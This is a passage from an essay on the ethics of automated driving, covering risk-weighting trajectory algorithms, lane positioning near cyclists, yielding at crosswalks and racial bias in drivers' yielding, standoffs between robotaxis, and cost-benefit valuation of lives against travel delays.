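Engineers have also tried to program the distribution of risk directly. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp presented one such program in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023). Like most driving software, the program compares many possible paths, but it estimates the risk to each road user separately. It gives priority to paths that stay below a maximum acceptable risk and selects the one with the best overall score. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum, for example, the car stays behind.

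To estimate how badly a collision would hurt the people in vehicle A, the software first calculates how suddenly A's speed would change:

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\sqrt{v_A^2 + v_B^2 - 2v_A v_B\cos\alpha}$$

Here m is each vehicle's mass, v its speed and α the angle between the vehicles' directions of travel. If a 1.5-tonne car collides with a 15-tonne truck, the car's speed changes ten times as much as the truck's. The software then uses American crash records to convert the change in speed into a harm score between 0 and 1. It calculates this score separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. A person's risk on a path is their risk at the path's most dangerous moment.

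Four terms determine the cost of these risks:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The weights w determine how much each term matters.

| Term | What it measures | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| $J_B$ | Average risk to all road users | Favours a low total risk |
| $J_E$ | Average difference in risk between pairs of road users | Favours an equal distribution |
| $J_M$ | Greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | Favours whoever could be worst off |
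| $J_R$ | Risk for which road users are themselves responsible | Gives less weight to risks people create |

If a path is within the maximum risk, the software also counts discomfort and delay against it. If no path is within that limit, the software compares paths by risk alone. The harm scores do not depend on anyone's age or sex.

The average and equality terms can favor different lane positions. Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 1 and a nearby cyclist a risk of 5, in any small unit. The average is 3 and the difference is 4, so with equal weights the two terms add up to 7. A second path raises the passenger's risk to 5 and leaves the cyclist's at 5. The average is then 5 and the difference is 0, for a total of 5. If the other terms are equal, the software will choose the second path, which is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist.

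This can happen with any number of road users. If there are n of them, raising the lowest risk by a small amount δ adds δ/n to the average risk but takes 2δ/n off the average difference. The software will therefore favour pointless increases in risk whenever the weight for equality is more than half the weight for average risk, as it was in the tests by Geisslinger and colleagues, which used equal weights. The problem may be rare, because few real manoeuvres make one person less safe without helping anybody else, and it is easy to avoid by choosing a lower weight for equality.

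The researchers ran the software in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a selfish version, which protected only the automated car, and a standard version that ignored risk. They analyzed the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Compared with the selfish version, the ethical one considerably reduced the highest risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's risks stayed similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car's passengers because a collision would hurt them more.

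There were too few simulated crashes to show much about actual injuries, and the total harm to all other road users was similar in the ethical and selfish versions. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and didn't react to the automated car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the tests. They did not recommend particular weights or a maximum acceptable risk, and wanted society to choose these. The Technical University of Munich, where the team worked, announced plans to test the software on its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

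Li and Okhrin (2025) later built on this method in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, using a similar measure of risk to train a car by trial and error. Their software chooses a speed and a sideways position, and learns to drive efficiently while keeping the total expected risk to everyone below a limit. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training repeats them more often. In tests based on recordings of real traffic, their method reduced risk compared with other methods. The designers have to choose the risk limit as well as the reward used in training.

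Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise Geisslinger's team for treating risk as the same from everyone's point of view. They give the example of an automated car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot. The automated car's sensors may show plenty of room, but the other driver didn't know the car was there. The criticism is only partly fair, because the team's software accounts for one party being hurt more than the other, though not for how well other people can predict what the automated car will do.

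Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios with software that could minimise the car's own risk, other people's risk, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk worked worst overall, since it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting the others much better.

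These percentages don't translate directly into injuries. The estimated risk to other drivers depends partly on how uncertain they are about what the automated car will do, which the researchers set by hand to low, moderate or high for each simulation. The setting also affected how the car drove. In one merging scenario, the car sped up and took a narrow gap when uncertainty was low, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when uncertainty was moderate or high.

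### Should a car count the people in other vehicles?

Most participants in the surveys apparently thought that the number of people at risk should matter. Geisslinger's harm formula does not include it, so a minibus carrying eight people gets the same harm score as one with only a driver. Whether it is better to include the number depends partly on how much a car can achieve by counting the people at risk.

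Suppose that a collision with the vehicle on the left would kill N_L people on average, and one with the vehicle on the right N_R. In the middle of the gap, the two collisions are equally likely. As in the cyclist example, the probability of each halves with every extra distance h between the vehicles. The position with the fewest expected deaths is then this far from the middle, towards the right:

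$$x = \frac{h}{2}\log_2\frac{N_L}{N_R}$$

If h is 20 centimetres and a collision would kill everyone in the other vehicle, a car with five people on its left and one on its right should move about 23 centimetres to the right. If either collision would also kill the car's own passenger, the possible death tolls become six and two, and the best shift is only 16 centimetres. So even a completely unselfish passenger has a reason to stay nearer the middle.

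Most cars carry one or two people. If an empty automated car has a car carrying two people on its left and a car carrying one on its right, the best position within the lane reduces expected deaths by about 6%. But it also raises the risk to the person travelling alone by 41%, while lowering the risk to each of the other two by 29%. People who usually travel alone would repeatedly get less room, so the extra risk would not even out over their lifetimes.

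Counting people reliably is also hard. Cameras may miss a child in the back seat. Vehicles could report how many people they carry, but drivers would then have a reason to report imaginary passengers, and the system would collect information that many people would rather keep private. For ordinary cars, a 6% reduction under favourable assumptions doesn't seem worth these problems.

The case for counting people is strongest with a full bus, because it visibly carries many people and the difference in numbers is large. Even then, the number of passengers matters less than the number a collision would hurt. A car that brushes the side of a bus is unlikely to kill anyone on board.

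### What a cyclist is owed

This distinction between the number of people and the likely harm matters especially for cyclists. In the German survey, participants put the car closer to a cyclist as the number of people in the vehicle on its other side increased. But the survey assumed that every collision would kill everyone involved, which removed the main reason for giving cyclists more room, their greater risk of being hurt.

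Suppose, more realistically, that a sideways collision kills one car occupant in 1,000 and one cyclist in 20. These figures are also invented, but a car body protects people better than a bicycle. Hitting a car with five occupants would then cause 0.005 deaths on average, and hitting a cyclist 0.05. If we ignore harm to the automated car's own passengers, the formula puts the automated car 33 centimetres from the middle, away from the cyclist. If every collision killed everyone, the same formula would put it 23 centimetres from the middle, towards the cyclist.

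The vulnerability of cyclists therefore justifies giving them extra room without favouring them, because the same rule would protect anyone likely to be badly hurt in a collision. Krügel and Uhl consider a further reason, that cyclists put other people at less risk than drivers do. Geisslinger and colleagues include this idea in their responsibility term, which gives slightly less weight to risks to people in motor vehicles, depending on the vehicle's mass, even if they drive perfectly.

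Giving less weight to the safety of people in heavier vehicles is fair in one respect, because someone who chooses a heavy vehicle gains protection and puts others in more danger, while a cyclist does the opposite. But people don't always have much choice. A nurse who works nights may need a car, and a passenger in a van may not have chosen the van. Giving their safety less weight because of their vehicle seems harsh, especially if the driver is careful.

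There is little public support for this further bonus. In Germany, participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with a single occupant, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the eight-country study, participants in every country gave cyclists no bonus beyond what their vulnerability justified. Motorcyclists also show why the two reasons need separate treatment. They are nearly as exposed as cyclists but can do more damage, so they have a strong claim to room based on their vulnerability and a weaker one based on how little danger they pose to others.

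Both reasons count against giving a truck extra room at a small car's expense. The truck's wobble may still justify some shift away from it, but a designer who gives cyclists more room for either reason should also give people in small cars some extra room.

How much room the cyclist gets also depends on how designers weigh different people's interests. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores four ways of dealing with a cyclist ahead by how well each suits the driver, the cyclist and a policymaker. When the three had equal weight, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. More weight for the cyclist favoured a different manoeuvre, and more weight for the policymaker favoured staying behind. Even small changes in the weights could change the result.

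A minimum distance prevents this trade-off. German law, for example, requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist in town, and 2 metres elsewhere. The minimum also allows for things that are easy to leave out of crash calculations. Cyclists swerve around potholes, and a close pass can frighten them even without contact, so some may give up cycling.

A car usually can't leave a cyclist 1.5 metres of room while staying in its own lane. A cyclist riding 75 centimetres from the kerb takes up about the first 1.05 metres of a 3.5-metre lane, including half the width of the handlebars. A car 1.8 metres wide that stays in the lane can leave at most 65 centimetres. To leave 1.5 metres, it has to move 85 centimetres across the line, and if the other lane isn't clear, it has to wait behind the cyclist.

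## Yielding at crosswalks and junctions

A car that waits behind a cyclist gives up a little time to protect somebody else, and so does a car that slows for a crosswalk. But when a delivery van hides part of the crosswalk, the car has to slow for a pedestrian who may not be there.

### How fast can a car pass the van?

Let s be the sight distance, meaning how far away the car is when its sensors can first detect somebody at the kerb. If the car takes τ seconds to react and then brakes at b, it travels vτ before it starts braking and v²/2b while it brakes. Both distances have to fit within s, so the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

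$$v = -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + 2bs}$$

If a car brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of half a second, the highest speed from which it can stop within its sight distance is about 10.7 m/s (39 km/h) for 15 metres and 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) for 10 metres.

Sight distance depends partly on where the car is in the road. Suppose the van sticks out 2 metres from the kerb and the pedestrian stands at the kerb 5 metres beyond it. A sensor on the car's nose that passes 2 metres from the van's side has a clear line to the pedestrian from 10 metres away. Passing 4 metres from the van increases this to 15 metres and lets the car drive 9 km/h faster, but would probably put it on the wrong side of the road. If a child stands only a metre beyond the van and the sensor passes 2 metres from the van's side, the sight distance shrinks to 2 metres and the safe speed to 10 km/h.

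Driving a little too fast makes a surprisingly large difference. If a child runs out when the car is 10 metres away, these are the results:

| Speed when the child appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 35 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 30 km/h | Car stops about 5 cm short |

Slowing from 35 to 30 km/h takes more off the impact speed than slowing from 50 to 40.

The formula gives the speed at which the car can stop for anyone who might be there. Designers still have to decide how likely a pedestrian must be before the car slows that much. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h, driving 10 metres at that speed and then speeding up again costs about 1.6 seconds if the car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s². Suppose that an impact at 45 km/h kills one pedestrian in ten, and that a death costs 40 years of life. If q is the chance that somebody runs out at just the wrong moment,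 slowing down saves more time than it costs when

$$0.1 \times q \times 40\ \text{years} > 1.6\ \text{seconds}$$

This is true if q is above about 1 in 80 million. Counting injuries would lower the threshold, while counting everyone the car delays would raise it, to about 1 in 16 million if five people are delayed. A car that followed this rule might slow down when school lets out but drive past at midnight.

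The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that many short delays can together equal the loss of a life. Even a designer who accepts that assumption would struggle to estimate q. If 10,000 cars a day pass the crosswalk, an event with a chance of 1 in 80 million per car happens there about once in 22 years. The estimate therefore has to come from near misses, or from other crosswalks that someone considers similar.

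At a junction, the car has to decide how large a gap in the traffic it needs. Suppose it wants to turn left across a lane where vehicles arrive at random. Its average wait for a gap depends on the shortest one it will accept:

| Shortest gap accepted | Wait with a vehicle every 6 seconds on average | Wait with a vehicle every 3 seconds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3 seconds | 8 seconds |
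| 7 seconds | 6 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 16 seconds | 71 seconds |

A very cautious setting delays the car by a few seconds on a quiet road, but on a busy one the car blocks the junction, and drivers stuck behind it may start taking risks.

### Whom do human drivers stop for?

At most crosswalks, the driver can see the pedestrian clearly and decides whether to stop. Several field studies suggest that this decision depends partly on who is waiting.

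*Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014) tested whether drivers yield differently to Black and white pedestrians. In autumn 2013, three Black and three white men in their twenties took turns trying to cross a busy one-way street in downtown Portland, Oregon, at a marked crosswalk with no traffic light. They had similar builds, wore the same clothes, and stood at the edge of the crosswalk facing the oncoming cars. Across the 88 attempts analysed, an average of two cars passed a Black man before one stopped, compared with one car for a white man. The Black men waited 9.8 seconds on average, 32% longer than the white men's 7.4 seconds.

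The first car to arrive stopped in 56% of the white men's attempts and 49% of the Black men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap arose after the first car. Two or more cars passed in 45% of the Black men's attempts and 22% of the white men's. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may copy the driver in front when that driver fails to stop. With only three men in each group, some of the difference could also come from how individual men stood or looked at drivers.

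Most of the same team later ran a larger experiment on Belmont Street, also in Portland, with women as well as men. Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, tested the crossing before and after the city marked it with stripes, signs and a stop line. The table compares the two sites, with men and women combined for Belmont Street:

| Crosswalk | First car stopped for white / Black pedestrians | Average wait of white / Black pedestrians |
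|---|---|---|
| Downtown, marked | 56% / 49% | 7.4 s / 9.8 s |
| Belmont Street, unmarked | 3% / 2% | 28 s / 28 s |
| Belmont Street, marked | 59% / 49% | 8.3 s / 8.5 s |

Hardly any drivers stopped for pedestrians at the unmarked crosswalk. After the city marked it, the first car stopped more often for white pedestrians than for Black pedestrians, but this time the difference had no measurable effect on how long people waited. Drivers also stopped closer to Black pedestrians. They stayed behind the stop line for more than half of the white pedestrians but for only 29% of the Black men. Only one Black woman completed the second round, so the results for Black women are weak.

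The markings had a far larger effect than race. They raised the share of attempts in which any car stopped from 19% to 97% and cut the average wait by about 20 seconds.

Results from Las Vegas are more mixed. In *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (Coughenour, Clark and colleagues, 2017), one white and one Black woman crossed multilane roads in a rich and a poor neighbourhood. The first car in the nearest lane stopped for a woman waiting at the kerb 71% of the time in the poor neighbourhood and 52% in the rich one. In the rich neighbourhood, significantly more cars drove through the crosswalk while the Black woman was in the road than while the white woman was. JBHE's *UNLV Study Finds That Motorists Are Less Likely to Yield* reports that overall, 20.6% of drivers failed to yield to the Black woman in the crosswalk, compared with 2.9% for the white woman.

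That difference is worrying because a person in the road is in much more danger than one at the kerb. But the study compared only two people. The comparison between neighbourhoods is also weak, since the roads had different speed limits and numbers of lanes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Study Drivers less likely to brake for African American pedestrians* pointed out.

Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020) ran a later study in Las Vegas, *Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians*, with two women and two men as the pedestrians, and recorded 461 cars. Drivers yielded to white pedestrians 31% of the time and to non-white pedestrians 25% of the time, and they yielded to women more often than to men. Only the price of the car was a statistically significant predictor of yielding. The odds of yielding fell by 3% for every extra $1,000, so they were about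 60% lower for a $40,000 car than for a $10,000 one.

Age may also affect whether drivers yield. In *Yielding behavior of Israeli drivers*, Rosenbloom, Nemrodov and Eliyahu (2006) watched ordinary pedestrians at a busy crosswalk during rush hour, when at most 53% of drivers yielded. Many of the older drivers favoured pedestrians in their own age group, while those under 26 showed no such tendency. The researchers did not control how the pedestrians dressed or behaved, so age may not fully explain this pattern.

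Yielding customs also differ from place to place. In 2015 Robert Schneider and Rebecca Sanders asked pedestrian safety practitioners across North America how drivers yielded, and reported notable geographic differences. *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China* cites earlier research in which some drivers sped up to discourage people from crossing.

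Together, the studies make it likely that some American drivers are slower to stop for Black pedestrians, but the size of the effect varies a lot and most of the experiments used only a few people.

### Would software copy the pattern?

Himmelreich warned that a car trained on human driving could pick up human biases about yielding. A network trained to imitate drivers learns to use anything in its input that helps predict what they did. If drivers in the recordings stopped less often for Black pedestrians, and the camera images show skin colour, then skin colour improves the prediction. The neighbourhood or a style of clothing could also improve it, though less directly.

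Imitation can enlarge a bias when it turns a tendency into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose that a network learns from drivers who stop for 59% of white pedestrians and 49% of Black ones, as the first drivers did at the marked Belmont Street crosswalk. If it stops at the same rates, it will have the same gap of ten percentage points. If it always picks the more common action, it will stop for every white pedestrian and for no Black ones. Real networks use many other cues, such as whether a person is walking or standing still, so the outcome would be less extreme, but the gap could still grow.

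The bias could also enter through the software's predictions, even if the software was never trained to copy drivers' decisions to yield. If drivers often fail to stop for Black pedestrians, the recordings will show Black pedestrians waiting at the kerb more often. A network trained on those recordings to predict who is about to step into the road could assign them a lower probability of doing so, which would make the car less likely to slow down.

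There is little direct evidence that any of this happens in cars on the road. No one appears to have published a test that sends matched pedestrians to a crosswalk in front of driverless cars and counts which cars stop, as the Portland researchers did with human drivers. Researchers have instead studied programs that detect pedestrians in camera images. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson and colleagues found that several common programs were somewhat worse at detecting people with darker skin. In 2023 Xinyue Li and colleagues found that pedestrian detectors missed children considerably more often than adults. These were research programs, and robotaxis often have laser sensors and radar as well as cameras. The studies also did not test whether cars learn to stop less readily for some of the pedestrians they do detect.

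Engineers could test for a learned bias in simulation by changing only the pedestrian's skin colour and comparing when the car brakes. The simulated people have to look realistic for the result to mean much, but an unexplained difference would be hard to defend.

Engineers shouldn't remove every difference in how cars respond to pedestrians, though. Goddard and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers yielded more often to pedestrians carrying a cane, and few people would want a self-driving car to do otherwise. Someone with a cane may need longer to cross, and a small child may run without looking, so there is good reason to give them more time, but no reason to give anyone less because of their skin colour. For cues that are harder to judge, such as clothes or neighbourhood, engineers can check whether the cue still helps predict how people move once the software has accounted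 for their speed, position and direction.

### If the car always stops

Copying human drivers has another problem, because pedestrians may treat automated vehicles differently. The economic game of chicken shows why. In the classic version, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Adam Millard-Ball, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied the game to crosswalks in the article "Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities". The possible outcomes are:

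| | Car keeps going | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian loses time | Both lose time |
| **Pedestrian crosses** | Collision | Car's occupants lose time |

The pedestrian and the driver would each prefer to go first, but would rather wait briefly than collide. The game has two stable outcomes, in which neither could do better by changing only their own choice. Either the pedestrian crosses and the driver yields, or the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going. Millard-Ball (2016) explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians on most streets usually wait, even when they have the right of way. They have far more to lose, and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone.

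The probability of such a driver matters a great deal. Let g be what a pedestrian gains by not having to wait, h the harm of being hit, and p the chance that the car fails to stop. Crossing is better than waiting if

$$p < \frac{g}{g+h}$$

If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting, a pedestrian should cross in front of an approaching car only when the chance of being hit is below about 1 in a million. A human driver who fails to stop for one pedestrian in 10,000 is far too dangerous by that standard, but an automated car that fails to stop for one in 10 million is safe enough. A pedestrian who knows this can step out whenever the automated car has room to brake.

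UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reports that the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model lost to a conventional car but won against a self-driving one. Millard-Ball therefore predicted that in a city full of automated vehicles, pedestrians would cross wherever they liked, cyclists would take the middle of the lane, and traffic in dense centres would slow down. Manufacturers cannot easily prevent this by making their cars less careful. Maclean's *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* notes that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for their vehicles' collisions, which gives a company a strong reason to make its cars avoid any contact with pedestrians.

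Some engineers call a related difficulty the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot surrounded by people never finds a safe enough moment to move. Camara and colleagues (2021) study it with a model called sequential chicken, in which a car and a pedestrian approach the same spot and each repeatedly decides whether to slow down. If they can signal their intentions only by how they move, the best strategy for each includes a small chance of letting a collision happen, because otherwise the other would have no reason to give way.

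It would be very hard to justify a car that occasionally hits someone to make pedestrians behave. But a car can put mild pressure on people without credibly threatening to hit them, by edging forward, sounding its horn or, like Waymo's more assertive cars, setting off as soon as a pedestrian has cleared its path. These tactics rely on people being unsure what the car will do next. They also work best on people who are nervous or slow, so those who need the most time to cross may get less than everyone else.

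The prediction of slower traffic assumes that people know which cars are automated. *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, in The Drive, explains that people who are unsure might wait. Large roof sensors have made robotaxis easier to recognise, but they still share almost every street with human drivers. The prediction also assumes that people play the game consistently, and they do not do so very consistently. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and tested 32 pairs of people. Their behaviour varied widely and did not match the standard solution of the game. Some people are presumably cautious or polite even when they could safely insist on going first.

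Incidents since robotaxis spread provide limited support for the prediction. In September 2026, a man hid behind a pole and jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped, both then and each time he tried again. Carscoops' *PSA* reports that a Jeep got stuck behind it and had to change lanes. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number, while the car stayed where it was. A human driver might also have stopped, but the men could be confident that this car would not try to push past them.

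Such incidents show that people can exploit a cautious car, but not that pedestrians in general have started crossing at will or that robotaxis have slowed a whole city's traffic. The absence of gridlock does not refute Millard-Ball's prediction, which concerned cities where automated vehicles dominate the roads.

In the summer of 2026, researchers in Chemnitz, Germany, had a shuttle approach pedestrians at different speeds while simulating control by an automated system, a driver on board or a remote driver. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) reports that who or what was driving made no significant difference to how people experienced the encounter. These are early results from a campus, where participants were not trying to get to work and knew that researchers were watching.

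### When robotaxis block each other

Automated vehicles also have to give way to each other. In October 2026, a Waymo and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox came face to face in a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. A Tesla Cybercab was also involved, and none of the three could get through. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, called it the first three-way showdown on film. The fullest account, *无人驾驶名场面* (2026) from the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技), cites the person who filmed it, who said the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab moved back and forth, trying to reverse out of the way.

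Kuai Keji blames the lack of communication between companies. Human drivers can settle who goes first with a glance or a wave, but each robotaxi had only its own sensors. This explanation is plausible, though a video shows only how the cars moved, not what their software was computing.

Cars from the same company can also block each other, so separate software cannot fully explain standoffs. In December 2025, three Waymos ended up nose to nose on a residential street in San Francisco, and two of them apparently touched. Hoodline's *Robotaxi Showdown Traps Drivers on Quiet San Francisco Block* (2025) describes neighbours boxed in and other drivers stuck behind the cars. Sometimes a simple mistake causes the standoff. In November 2026, a Waymo in Austin turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between it and another Waymo (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab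 sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*).

Identical software can make a deadlock worse. If two cars in matching positions follow the same rule, they may both wait, then both reverse, then both move forward again, like two people trying to pass in a corridor. Adding some randomness helps. If every five seconds each car independently has a 50% chance of reversing and otherwise stays put, the cars make different choices half the time, and the standoff lasts ten seconds on average. The chance that it lasts more than half a minute is 1 in 64. A fixed convention, such as having the car closer to a wide part of the street back up, would be even quicker.

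A convention works only if everyone follows it, and each company has a reason not to, because it wants its own passengers to get through first. If one company programmed its cars to reverse whenever they met another robotaxi, competitors would soon have their cars drive straight at them. Millard-Ball warned in 2016 that automated vehicles might cut in front of each other because the other car would reliably brake. The companies could agree on a rule, or a city could impose one. Either would also help the residents and drivers behind the robotaxis, who lose time in a standoff and have no say in the software.

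### Courtesy and priority

People can reasonably care about who gives way to whom even when the risk of injury is the same. This is true even though a standoff in a narrow street rarely threatens anyone's life and the wait at a Portland crosswalk was only a few seconds.

Drivers often treat stopping for a pedestrian as a favour. In the first Portland experiment it was one, because Oregon law required drivers to stop only after a pedestrian had stepped into the crosswalk. Until then, drivers could choose whom to stop for. Goddard and colleagues compare the extra waiting to other small slights that wear people down when repeated. In focus groups held by Kahn and colleagues, Black residents of Portland said that drivers treated them differently because of their race, either by not stopping or by crowding them in the crosswalk, and that this made walking more stressful.

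How a car stops also matters. In the Chemnitz experiments, pedestrians' impressions depended substantially on how the shuttle braked and where it stopped. Early, gentle braking lets a person cross without hurrying. A late, hard stop close to the crosswalk may be just as safe for someone who trusts the car, but many people will reasonably read it as pressure, which a designer who measured only injuries would miss.

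Software may be incapable of courtesy, since it has no goodwill towards anybody, but the company that writes it can show more or less respect for the people its cars meet, much as an architect can by building a ramp instead of steps. Automation could also improve on human courtesy. If a car stops for everyone who is waiting, no one has to depend on a driver's mood or prejudice. For human drivers, Kahn and colleagues similarly recommended markings and enforcement that make stopping feel less optional.

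Himmelreich asks whether pedestrians should then have priority everywhere. There is a good case for it on quiet streets. Pedestrians mostly wait today because cars could kill them, which is a poor reason to give cars priority in a public space. If that danger shrinks, children could play outside and old people could cross near their homes without walking to the next traffic light. Since the 1970s, the Netherlands has had residential streets where people may use the whole width and cars drive at walking pace.

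How much yielding delays drivers depends heavily on how many people want to cross. Suppose each person takes five seconds to cross a two-lane street and people arrive at random. With 120 pedestrians an hour at one crossing, the street is clear for cars about 85% of the time. With 720 an hour, it is clear only 37% of the time, often in gaps too short for more than a car or two. A traffic light that gave the same 720 people 20 seconds of every minute would give cars the other 67% of the time. Each pedestrian would then wait 13 seconds on average, for a combined wait of nearly three hours for every hour the light operates.

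Neither arrangement is obviously unfair. A full bus stuck behind a steady trickle of shoppers may have a better claim to the road than any one of them, and an ambulance certainly does. The speed of private cars alone seems a weaker reason to keep pedestrians waiting in a crowded centre. Millard-Ball describes the choice as one for planners, who could fence off the pavements and punish jaywalkers to keep traffic moving, or turn central streets over to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge. Fencing would be an odd response to safer cars, because it would restrict pedestrians when they least needed protection.

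Mixed traffic is the strongest reason for going slowly. Someone who gets used to stepping out in front of robotaxis may one day do it in front of a driver who is reading a message. *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026), a British study, raises a similar concern about ordinary road markings. It found that simple painted crossings could make junctions safer, but called for research into whether they would make junctions without them less safe. Until nearly all vehicles stop reliably, a city that gives pedestrians priority everywhere would need low speed limits for human drivers too, because a person who misjudges which cars are automated will usually survive if everyone drives at 20 km/h.

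## Weighing small risks spread over many people

A low speed limit delays every driver slightly and protects a few pedestrians whom nobody can identify in advance. A cautious setting for half-hidden crosswalks does the same. Suppose a fleet passes such crosswalks a billion times a year, and slowing down more would add two seconds to each pass and save one pedestrian's life a year on average. On any single pass, the faster setting adds a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody, which most drivers would ignore. But over five years, it has a more than 99% chance of killing at least one person.

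A two-second delay is just as easy to ignore, but a billion of them add up to about 556,000 hours, or 63 years. Is it right to add them up and weigh the total against a death?

### What the delay costs

Cost-benefit analysis weighs the two by converting both into money. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) values an hour of one person's travel time at $21.80 and the prevention of one death at $13.7 million, and assumes 1.52 people per vehicle. The number of deaths that the delay must prevent to be worth its cost is then

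$$D = \frac{10^9 \times 2 \times 1.52 \times 21.80}{3600 \times 13{,}700{,}000} \approx 1.34$$

The delay costs about $18.4 million a year. If every car carries one person, the cost falls to $12.1 million, and slowing down has to prevent only 0.88 deaths a year to justify it. An empty robotaxi has no passengers to delay, so the case for slowing it down is stronger.

With 1.52 people per car, saving one life a year does not justify the delay. Counting injuries can reverse this result. Goodall's 2017 slides list federal values for injuries, which put a serious injury, such as an open fracture of the upper arm, at 10.5% of the value of a life. If one in ten pedestrians hit dies and the other nine are seriously injured, a setting that saves one life also prevents nine serious injuries, worth another 0.95 lives. The total of 1.95 is well above 1.34, so the fleet should slow down. The examples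 below count only deaths, to keep the comparisons simple.

The $13.7 million is the "value of a statistical life". Goodall explains that it comes from the extra wages workers accept for more dangerous jobs. If 100,000 workers would each take $137 to accept an additional 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they accept $13.7 million for one expected death. This doesn't mean any of them would sell their life for that amount. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, but the other figures here use 2024.

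Dividing the value of a life by the value of an hour gives about 628,000 hours, so one death equals 72 years of delay under the official figures. The figures Goodall cited in 2016, $9.4 million per life and $13.30 per hour, imply 81 years. The value of time has since risen faster than the value of a life, so a delay now has to prevent about 12% more deaths to pass the test.

### Cautions about the method

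Goodall recommends managing risk with such calculations, but warns that the value of a statistical life does not reflect who bears the risk or who benefits from it. At the crosswalk, for example, the passengers save two seconds while the pedestrians bear most of the danger.

The figure is also unsuitable when a death is nearly certain. Goodall points out that nobody may pay $9.4 million and then legally kill someone, and that people don't consult the figure when miners are trapped underground. Goodall suggests making the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely. To apply this to a fleet, designers would first have to decide which probability is relevant. The adjustment would hardly matter if they used the chance of a death on one pass, which is tiny, but it could matter a great deal if they used the chance of at least one death in a year, which is 63% when the expected number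 is one.

In the slides, Goodall adds that cost-benefit analysis averages inconsistently across a population, often needs human guidance, and was meant for large, slow decisions. The last point is a good reason not to have a car calculate the price of a life at every crosswalk, but it is a weaker objection to using the method for a fleet's settings, which engineers can discuss for months. Goodall also notes that the method often horrifies the public. Any speed the company chooses implies a price for a life, though people may find it cold to set one at all.

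### Can tiny effects be ignored?

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against treating very small risks as zero, which a designer might do with a one-in-a-billion risk to avoid the trade-off. In his example, engineers ignore every risk of one in a million or less, and each of the many components in a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With enough components and reactors, the engineers would soon have run that risk a million times, so they have no reason to leave it out of the calculation, even though the chance is small each time.

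Parfit made a similar argument about effects too small to notice. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims, and together they cause agony. He concluded that an act can be wrong because of its effects even if nobody can perceive them.

If that is right, designers can't ignore the two-second delays either. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) takes this position, although some research suggests that very small time savings may be worth almost nothing. The department found no persuasive evidence for any particular cut-off, and noted that every large change in travel time is made up of smaller ones. Driving software has many settings, and if designers ignored a two-second delay each time they made a setting more cautious, thirty changes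 could add a minute to a journey.

However, even if we count every tiny effect, we still have to decide how to compare them. A fleet that takes a tiny chance of killing someone often enough will eventually kill someone, whereas if it delays a great many people by two seconds, no one loses more than a little time. So someone can accept both of Parfit's arguments and still deny that any number of short delays to different people can outweigh a death.

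Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, discusses partial aggregation, the view that enough fairly serious harms can outweigh a very serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. Many people would probably agree that a large number of broken legs can outweigh a death, but a large number of two-second delays cannot. However, a daily commuter might lose several hours a year to those delays, which is harder to call trivial.

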